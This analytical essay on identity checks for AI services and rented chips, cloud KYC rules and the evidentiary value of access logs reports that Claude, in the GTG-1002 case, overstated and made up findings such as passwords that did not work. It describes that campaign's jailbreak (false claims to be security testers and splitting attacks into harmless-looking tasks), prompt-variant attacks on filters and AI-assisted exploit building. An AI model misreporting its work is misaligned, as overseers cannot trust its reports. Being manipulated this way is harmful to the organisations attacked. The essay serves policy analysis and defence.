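Testing what models can do is easier than finding out which ones criminals use. The security analyst Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees evidence that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack, but not much evidence that they commonly use it to create attacks on previously unknown flaws. He guesses that flaws several years old still earn them enough money. He doesn't say which models they use, but an open-weight model can write a phishing message, so these attackers would have little reason to put up with an identity check for a more capable model.

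According to Anthropic's records, the operator of the virus researchers' platform went back to Claude after a ban, which suggests that some capable offenders still want hosted models. But that operator also used more permissive models, so some offenders evidently divide their work between models.

These records cover only people who used Claude. An offender who went straight to an open-weight model would not appear in them, so they can't show what share of offenders prefer hosted models. A better measure would be a count of the AI services that criminals sell to one another, grouped by the model each runs on. Neither Sanabria's article nor Anthropic's case reports contain such a count.

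Zhang and colleagues found a small open-weight model on sale as GPT-5, so sellers' own descriptions of their models aren't reliable. A customer who thinks he has found a way around a provider's identity check may be using a model he could have downloaded for free.

### Whether open weights make identity checks pointless

The case against identity checks is that anyone who fails or avoids one will switch to an open-weight model, so the checks inconvenience honest users without preventing any misuse. This argument requires that open-weight models can do what misusers want and that misusers are able to run them.

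The claim about ability is true for phishing and other simple tasks, and increasingly for harder ones. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker read files on the computer of a user who visited a malicious page. But in the tests on simulated networks, the best hosted models could still do things in 2026 that open-weight models did rarely or not at all.

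Hardware is a temporary obstacle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, which are far more powerful than those in a home computer. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. People can also rent the hardware, or use an open-weight model that another company hosts. Price is not a barrier either. AISI estimated that one attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the hosted Claude models that it most resembled.

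Skill is a bigger obstacle than hardware. Discussing the Firefox result in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to set up a website and get victims to visit it. A hosted model that can manage a whole attack helps an unskilled person more than one that can complete only part of it.

The claim that everyone will switch is the weakest part of the argument. The adult-website study found that a fifth of the time people had spent on restricted sites was not spent on similar sites instead, even though those were free and required no identification. Somebody who impulsively asks an AI model for help with a crime may also lose interest if finding and setting up another model takes an evening. But giving up a crime is different from watching less pornography, and for many novices the easiest alternative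 is another company's chatbot rather than a downloaded model. If that chatbot requires no identification, switching may not delay them at all.

Organised criminals seem much less likely to stop. In May 2024, police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to spread malicious software, as part of Operation Endgame, a campaign against such services. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reported that Bumblebee had returned by October and that two other programs were back within three and six months. A gang that can rebuild its software after a police raid can probably install an open-weight model.

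Even if every misuser eventually switched to an open-weight model, a delay could be useful. Anthropic at first restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners. According to Fasano and colleagues, these partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This head start helps only if the software's owners fix the flaws and users install the fixes. The Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can lead an attacker to the flaw.

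People also disagree about how much defenders need restrictions of this kind. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

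In the autumn of 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed. If he is right, restricting access to such a model for a few months prevents less harm than its developers suggest. By the end of October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

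### How long the protection lasts

An identity check on a hosted model can keep an ability from misusers only while open-weight models lack it. If open-weight models trail by six months, an ability that first appears in a hosted model in January will be available in open-weight models by about July. A provider that waits until April to introduce the check gets only about three months of protection from it.

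While open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, an identity check can reduce harm even if most people switch. One of the best hosted models completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in 1 of 10. At those rates, if 100 people each made one attempt on a similar network, about 60 would succeed with the hosted model. If the check kept all of them out, and 20 gave up while 80 switched to Kimi K3, about 8 would succeed. Once an open-weight model matches the hosted one, about 48 of those 80 would succeed, and the check would prevent only about 12 break-ins.

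The stronger model's advantage shrinks sooner if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-guarded network, early failures might alert defenders, so the stronger model would keep more of its advantage.

Identity checks might also affect how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of copying Claude. If identity checks slowed this kind of copying, the gap could widen, but they would probably have to stop people from reselling access as well.

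The abilities that identity checks could protect changed several times during 2026. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and by late July the open-weight Kimi K3 had done it once. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two hosted OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards off, had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI doesn't report testing an open-weight model on that network. By December, a check meant to keep people from attacking a small, weakly defended network had already lost much of its value. If open-weight models continue to trail by six or seven months, a check on who may use the newer ability would be useful until about the middle of 2027.

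## Identity checks on rented computing power

Running the largest open-weight models takes data-centre chips that few people own, so many users rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs customers' programs on its own computers. The provider could check who these users are, even though the model's developer can't. Companies also rent chips, in far larger numbers, to train new models. Most proposals for identity checks on cloud customers concern training, because governments want to know who is building the most powerful systems and to stop some companies from doing so.

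### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider charges by the hour for each type of chip, so its bills show how much computing power a customer has used. It also knows who is paying, when the chips were in use and how the customer wanted them connected. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude that providers could probably use such data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

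Training and running a model produce different network traffic. During training, thousands of chips exchange data in regular bursts and send little outside their cluster. A company that offers a finished model to the public sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and its traffic may dip at night. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, list these signs as ways to spot a large training run without reading the customer's stored data.

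Providers normally don't see what customers use their chips for. For example, a provider can't tell what data a customer used to train a model without access to the customer's code and files. Business customers expect privacy, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look. A provider can ask what the chips are for, but it will struggle to verify the answer.

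Misuse of an open-weight model on rented chips is much harder to detect than misuse of a hosted model, where requests pass through the provider's filters. A cloud provider that rents out 16 chips for a weekend can't tell whether customers are using the model to find flaws in their own software or in a hospital's.

### A proposal for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, had already called for something similar.

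The threshold would be a total number of arithmetic operations, which a provider can calculate from its bills. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have reached it. Providers would watch for customers at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any that reached 100 per cent without completing the checks. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power.

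A customer would hand over its registration papers, its tax number and a list of its directors. The provider would also collect the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and of the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would check these against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that every customer was a real legal entity, partly so that an AI program trying to copy itself couldn't rent hardware.

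Providers would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company on a US trade blacklist, one with an unclear source of money, or one that asks for far more computing power than today's best models need. The government could then order the provider to suspend or end the customer's access, and could fine providers that broke the rules.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they feared it would drive Chinese companies to providers in other countries or speed up China's own chip industry. Renting also allows more control than exporting, since a provider can see how much a customer uses a chip and switch it off at any time, while the United States can't recall a chip it has exported.

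They also accepted that their proposal would miss some dangerous work. Smaller models already raised concerns about chemical weapons and hacking in 2023, but a threshold low enough to include them would burden ordinary businesses and produce too much information to be useful.

### Seventy million chip-hours or a few hundred

The amounts of computing power needed to train a leading model and to misuse an existing one are very far apart. Heim and Egan estimated the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assumed that it would achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would therefore take

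10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, it would cost about $350 million, and finishing in 60 days would take at least 48,000 chips.

The table compares this with two hypothetical jobs. In one, a criminal group fine-tunes an open-weight model on examples of successful frauds. In the other, the group only runs a large model over a weekend.

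| Job | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Cost at $5 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 48,000 | 60 days | About 70 million | About $350 million |
| Adapting an open-weight model | 64 | 7 days | 10,752 | About $54,000 |
| Running an open-weight model | 16 | 2 days | 768 | About $3,800 |

The training run uses about 90,000 times as many chip-hours as the weekend job. The H100 is no longer new and prices have changed since 2023, but a different price would change every row in the same proportion. Even if chips were three times as fast, the training run would still need about 16,000 chips.

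A provider would look closely at a customer who was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, even if no law required it. According to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 chips in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the provider, and fewer than a dozen organisations trained models at the largest scale. The benefit of a legal duty would be to make providers find out who is behind the company that signs the contract and tell the government what they find.

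The weekend job looks like the work of a start-up or a university laboratory. Some misuse would need even less computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a cost of $46 for one attempt at its simulated network attack, which would pay for about nine chip-hours at this price. To identify such users, a provider would have to check almost every customer who rents an AI chip, which could be expensive. Financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion to comply with financial-crime rules in 2022, and Heim and Egan expected their proposal to be much cheaper because it would affect so few customers.

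Checking every customer's identity would probably deter few small-scale misusers, because a provider that can't see what customers run will detect very little misuse. The check would matter more if the misuse left traces elsewhere. For instance, if police traced an attack to a rented machine, they could ask the provider who had rented it.

### US rules from 2021 to 2026

The US government first became interested in identifying cloud customers because of hacking. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of people applying for accounts, to combat malicious activity online. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The initial threshold was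 10²⁶ operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud providers in January 2024. Heim and colleagues described the planned identification programme as essentially know-your-customer (KYC) checks for foreign customers, and argued for extending it to American customers who trained the largest models. No final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but that did not by itself cancel his own 2021 order.

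Export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The agency concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

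Members of Congress also tried to close the gap. A July 2023 bill would have banned helping anyone in China or Macau use restricted chips remotely. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

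### What is in force in December 2026

The main US rule on rented chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

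Data centres that already have the chips also need a licence if they later start serving such companies on this scale. Those that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 16,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s.

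With 750 H100s, the training run in the table would take more than ten years. The new limit therefore covers far smaller projects than Biden's order did, but it is still far too high to cover a criminal group with 16 chips. It also applies to the computing power a data centre provides at once, not to a customer's total use, so a Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s for several years without reaching it.

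The rule is stricter towards Chinese companies than Egan and Heim proposed, but much narrower for everyone else. It requires data centres to find out who owns their corporate customers, but an American fraudster or a European extortionist can still rent chips as before. How far the rule applies inside the United States is less clear, because the agency's summary refers to "overseas data centers" while the detailed description covers those "wherever located". The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

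Other governments don't appear to have an equivalent. Egan and Heim reviewed policy in the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2023. They found general plans for regulating AI but described no identity checks for people who rent chips. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for computing power, but it applies to companies that develop models.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

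Before November 2026, a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced American chip could usually rent one legally in a third country. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the new rule aimed to stop Chinese AI companies from doing this. The 90-day period suggests the agency believed some data centres were already selling such access on a large scale.

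Less is publicly known about which companies rented computing power, and how much. Morrison Foerster refers to earlier data-centre projects that gave companies from China and the other listed countries remote access, but doesn't name them. It adds that the agency has made "significant but contestable" assertions about whether those projects were legal. Some operators may therefore face questions about contracts they had thought were lawful.

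The new rule also covers the two most obvious ways to hide a Chinese customer. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and indirect access through an intermediary counts towards the limit. But the data centre's operator has to discover the connection first, and a laboratory could hide it behind a shell company, as Anthropic says MiniMax did to get access to models.

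### Whether the banking model would deter misuse

Supporters of KYC for computing power often point to banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting the largest training runs, and counts customer checks among the measures that would support "both compliance and deterrence". It uses anti-money-laundering rules as a model. But it is disputed whether those rules reduce laundering, so banking is a weak argument for expecting customer checks to work elsewhere.

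Banking history shows that penalties can change how banks behave. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then filed many more reports, and their customers became more evasive.

Penalties could deter data centres for the same reason. An operator has a known address, expensive buildings and a continuing need for American chips, so losing its supply is a serious threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States. The laboratories that want the chips have less to fear from being identified. Three of them kept copying Claude after Anthropic had named them, so the rule will probably affect such companies by denying them chips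 rather than deterring them.

Customers can split their orders to stay below a limit. After American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some people broke up larger sums, and Congress later made this a crime. To get 48,000 H100s without exceeding the November limit, a laboratory would need at least 64 separate data centres. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work, so training a single model across all 64 might still break the limit.

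Splitting a training run has been difficult because the chips have to exchange data very quickly, but it is becoming easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers spread large-scale training across locations with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips and achieved comparable results. To address this, Egan and Heim propose that providers share customer information, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both providers' lists. They warn that US competition law could hinder this. None of this affects small-scale misusers, whose orders are already far below any proposed limit.

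Egan and Heim also worried that customers would move to foreign providers if only the United States required checks, and that American companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. The November rule reduces this problem because it applies to the chips wherever they go, even inside foreign-made equipment. A provider in Malaysia that depends on Nvidia chips therefore has to comply. Providers can avoid the rule by using only Chinese chips, but their customers may have to accept slower hardware.

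Identity checks on rentals don't cover people who own their chips. Many of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, and Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might have to keep similar records of their internal use. That could work for a company with tens of thousands of chips, but a government would have trouble even finding a group with 16 chips. Such a group could also use a smaller model on an ordinary graphics card. Checks on small rentals would therefore mostly affect people who need a large model for a short time and can't afford to buy the hardware.

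## What access logs can and cannot prove about who did it

Tracing a harmful act to a person takes several steps. Suppose a hospital finds malicious software on its computers, and the police suspect that someone used a hosted model to write it. They have to show that the software came from the model, find the request that produced it, find the account that sent the request and link that account to a real name. They then have to establish who was typing and whether someone else had told that person to do it. Identity verification strengthens only the link between the account and the name.

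| Step | What supports it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to AI output | Distinctive text or code that matches a stored answer | Short or common output, later editing |
| Output to request | The provider's stored prompts and answers | Deletion, or a customer exempt from storage |
| Request to account | The login or API key that came with the request | Little, though a reseller's account may serve many people |
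| Account to name | Identity document, selfie, payment card | A forged, stolen or borrowed identity |
| Name to person at the keyboard | Internet addresses, devices, times of use, personal details in the chats | A stolen key, a shared account, automated requests |
| Person to whoever directed them | Messages, payments, an employment record | Intermediaries, or orders given outside the chat |

Because an error at any step can make the result wrong, the chances of getting each step right multiply. In an invented example, investigators have a 90 per cent chance of getting each of the other five steps right, but only a 30 per cent chance of correctly naming the person behind an unverified account. Their chance of getting every step right is about 18 per cent. An identity check that raised the 30 per cent to 95 would raise the total to 56 per cent, and a perfect check would raise it to 59. In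 practice the police seldom rely on a provider's log alone, and a suspect's phone or bank records can make up for a weak step.

### What providers keep, and for how long

A verified name is of little use if the provider has deleted the request. By default, OpenAI stores API prompts, answers and the results of its automated safety checks for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires that or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect someone from harm.

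When a user on one of Claude's consumer plans deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. But if an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged chats in business products such as Claude for Work. Five years after a flagged chat, an investigator might therefore learn that software had rated it as dangerous, but not what the user wrote.

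Suppose somebody uses OpenAI's API to write malicious software on 1 March, and the victim discovers the software on 20 April. Unless something about the request caused OpenAI to keep it longer than usual, OpenAI will have deleted the text by then. The police can ask a provider to preserve data while they apply for a warrant, and Anthropic notes that US agencies can request this for 90 days, but a request made after the deletion can't recover the text.

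Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but the virus researchers' platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 had also used a service with zero data retention.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers who reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By November the rule also covered versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company requires storage because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By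 default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and they can't alter the record of what they opened.

Many regulated companies found the new rule hard to accept. Anthropic gave eligible customers a temporary exemption for the Fable models and designed a system that keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts about serious misuse go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

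Relying on the customer's records to identify the culprit should work well when that person is an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, because the employer will usually want to know who it was. But if the customer is the culprit, it controls the main evidence against itself. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe misuse, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would tell a guilty customer when to stop.

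### Users known only to another business

Many people use a model through another company's app. The AI provider's customer is then the app company, so verifying that company's identity doesn't identify the app's users.

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that businesses sending it their users' requests attach a "safety identifier" for each user. If one user breaks the rules, OpenAI can block that identifier without cutting off the whole business. The business has to stop the blocked person from opening a new account. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* recommends hashing the user's name or email address, which means converting it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. The same address always produces the same string under the same method, so investigators who already suspect someone could hash that person's address and look for a match. For users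 who haven't logged in, the business can send a number that identifies only the session.

Anthropic is testing a comparable feature. A business can create a profile for each user and add details such as a country and a hashed email address, but Anthropic does not verify them, according to Anthropic's *User Profiles*. A profile can also represent a whole company that buys Claude through the business, in which case the profile doesn't distinguish between the company's employees.

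To identify one of these users, the police would usually have to ask the AI provider for the request and its identifier, and then ask the app company who that identifier belongs to. If the app company never asked for a name, verifying the company's directors would not help identify the user.

### An espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign shows that a provider can learn a lot from its records, but that outsiders may see little of the evidence. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government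 agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, mostly with widely available open-source tools, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

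The early steps of the chain are unusually strong in this case. An attacker who only asks for advice may do something quite different with it, but here Claude carried out much of the attack itself, so Anthropic could examine the operations as well as the conversation. However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so a log entry that describes a successful break-in doesn't prove that one took place.

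Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the later steps. The company calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group but didn't explain in its report how it reached that conclusion. It published no names or account details and didn't identify the victims, who might have been able to confirm the intrusions. It also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that security companies often publish so that others can search their own systems for the same intruders. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, it at least listed the kinds of evidence it had used, including internet addresses and request metadata.

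A provider can have good reasons to withhold such details, since publishing them could help the attackers avoid detection next time and victims may want privacy. Anthropic may well be right about China, but an outsider can't tell whether the evidence points to a government, a contractor working for one, or criminals in the same country, and a provider's records can show what an account did without showing who paid for it.

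Identity verification would have attached a name to each account, but a team that lied to Claude about its employer could presumably also have lied on a verification form or used somebody else's passport.

Automation also makes it harder to establish who was operating an account. Investigators can compare the times of an account's activity with a suspect's movements, but Claude worked for hours between human approvals, so a request logged at three in the morning may have been sent while the operator was asleep.

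### Warrants and criminal cases

Investigators have also begun to use AI records in ordinary criminal cases, usually when they already have a suspect. In April 2026, two University of South Florida students went missing, and police soon suspected one student's roommate. Prosecutors then cited the roommate's ChatGPT history. In the days before the students disappeared, he had allegedly asked about disposing of a body, according to AM 920 The Answer's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2 Florida students used ChatGPT*.

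In a case like this, the record is evidence of planning more than of identity. The police had found the suspect without it, and whether the account holder had shown OpenAI a passport would matter only if he denied that the account was his. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

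The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, which became public in October 2025, came from a Maine case in which investigators started with prompts and sought the person who had written them. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) summarises the court papers. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator of several websites for child sexual abuse material mentioned using ChatGPT and described specific prompts and replies. The government obtained a warrant for the account that matched them, requesting the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet.

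The prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. They were useful because they were distinctive. Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was very unlikely, because the warrant covered only an account that had received particular long replies. But a search for everyone who had looked up a street address might find party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist.

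OpenAI's data may not have been decisive even in this case. According to heise online's *Precedent*, investigators identified the suspect from remarks he had made himself. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unclear what they added to the investigation.

American police can get an AI user's name more easily than the user's conversations with the model. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under US law, so the government needs a warrant to read them. According to OpenAI (2025), a subpoena can be enough to get details such as a user's name, email address and payment information. A verified name could therefore help the police early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant.

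Governments still make few requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details and 62 of 75 requests for content, and it granted one of 10 emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The total of 794 is about 11 times the total for the second half of 2024. These counts leave out US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in broad ranges. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, so the average misuser has a tiny but growing chance of appearing in these figures.

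### Why a record might deter, and whom

Most of these records became useful only after a crime. A provider can act sooner if its filters or reviewers notice the request, but otherwise nobody reads the log until they have a reason to search it. The log can still deter people who expect someone to search it.

If the allegation in Florida is true, the prospect of leaving a record didn't stop the suspect from asking. The administrator in the Maine case talked openly about using ChatGPT, which suggests he didn't see it as a risk either. But court cases can't show how many other people were deterred, because someone who never asked leaves nothing for prosecutors to cite.

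A person might also be deterred from asking a chatbot for help but not from committing the crime. Someone who plans a killing and has read about the Florida case may look for advice in a library book instead. The provider then sees less misuse and the police lose a piece of evidence, but the victim is no safer unless the chatbot's help would have made the killing more likely.

### An account flagged before a shooting

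On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated systems had flagged conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police at the time, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that the company did not make a referral because people there had reviewed the account and had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so.

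British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California that September. Its lawsuit alleges that the company's reviewers recommended a referral to the police but its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI declined to give the provincial government the chats, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

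A passport check would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, which was based on what the user had written, but it might have mattered afterwards. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name had become public. If OpenAI had required identification for both accounts, it would have had a good chance of noticing that they belonged to the same person. A verified name would also have helped the police find her if the company had called them.

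OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report the account it banned in June. The minister, Evan Solomon, also wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The law professor Michael Geist disagreed with the push for wider reporting and called for companies to be more open about their practices instead (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*).

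The disagreement is partly about how many false alarms to accept. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and five of them are planning an attack. If its reviewers report four of the five and 2 per cent of the others, the police receive about 204 names, including 4 real threats. If the reviewers lower the threshold to catch all five, and so report 10 per cent of the others, the police receive about 1,005 names. They learn of one more attacker and about 800 more people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress. If accounts are verified, the police could visit each of those people at home.

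### When the name belongs to a victim

A verified name can lead the police to someone who has never used the model, because thieves can use another person's passport, account or API key.

This danger is greater than the overall rate of identity theft suggests, because stolen identities are more common among accounts used for crimes. Suppose a provider has a million verified accounts, of which 1,000 use a stolen or borrowed name. If 10 per cent of those 1,000 are used for a serious crime, and 1 in 10,000 of the honestly verified accounts are, each group contains about 100 criminal accounts. About half of the criminal accounts then have the wrong name, compared with 0.1 per cent of all accounts.

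Before investigators visit the named person, they can check whether the internet addresses and payment card fit that person, and whether that person had reported a lost passport. The selfie from the original identity check may show an impostor's face, unless the passport's owner was paid to take it.

### The privacy cost of a longer memory

Keeping logs longer would help when a harm comes to light slowly. Spies may stay in a network unnoticed for months, and eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. A provider that keeps records for only 30 days may have deleted the relevant ones by the time police ask for them.

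The objection is that stored conversations attract people who want to read them. Pfefferkorn sums this up for companies that hold user data as "if you keep it, they will come". Her example is Google, which used to store the locations of people's phones. After Google began to comply with warrants for the location data of everyone near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

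A similar warrant to an AI company might ask for every user who entered a certain prompt. OpenAI's policy is to require enough information to identify particular accounts, but Pfefferkorn questions how it would apply that policy if a prompt matched several people. She also asks whether the company would resist a warrant about prompts on protest, abortion or immigration status. In March 2026 she doubted that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie*, a case about location searches, would settle the matter for AI.

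Private parties also seek these records. In November 2025, The New York Times was demanding 20 million private ChatGPT conversations during its lawsuit with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI has a procedure for people seeking user data in civil cases, and says it will notify the user before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026).

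Identity verification makes an old conversation better evidence against a criminal, but also more damaging to an innocent user if it leaks, because the user can't pretend that somebody else wrote it.

Keeping flagged conversations for two years and deleting most others after a month or so seems a reasonable compromise, since it exposes far fewer people than storing everything. But it preserves only what the safety systems recognised at the time. GTG-1002 split its attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, and Anthropic noticed only when the activity continued. A more patient group might spread the same tasks over several months, so that the first requests would be deleted before anyone saw the pattern.

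### When no provider has a log

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, there is no access log, but investigators can still find evidence on the computer, such as the model itself, saved chats and half-finished code. That evidence may show who was at the keyboard better than a provider's log would, because the police have the device and can ask who had access to it.

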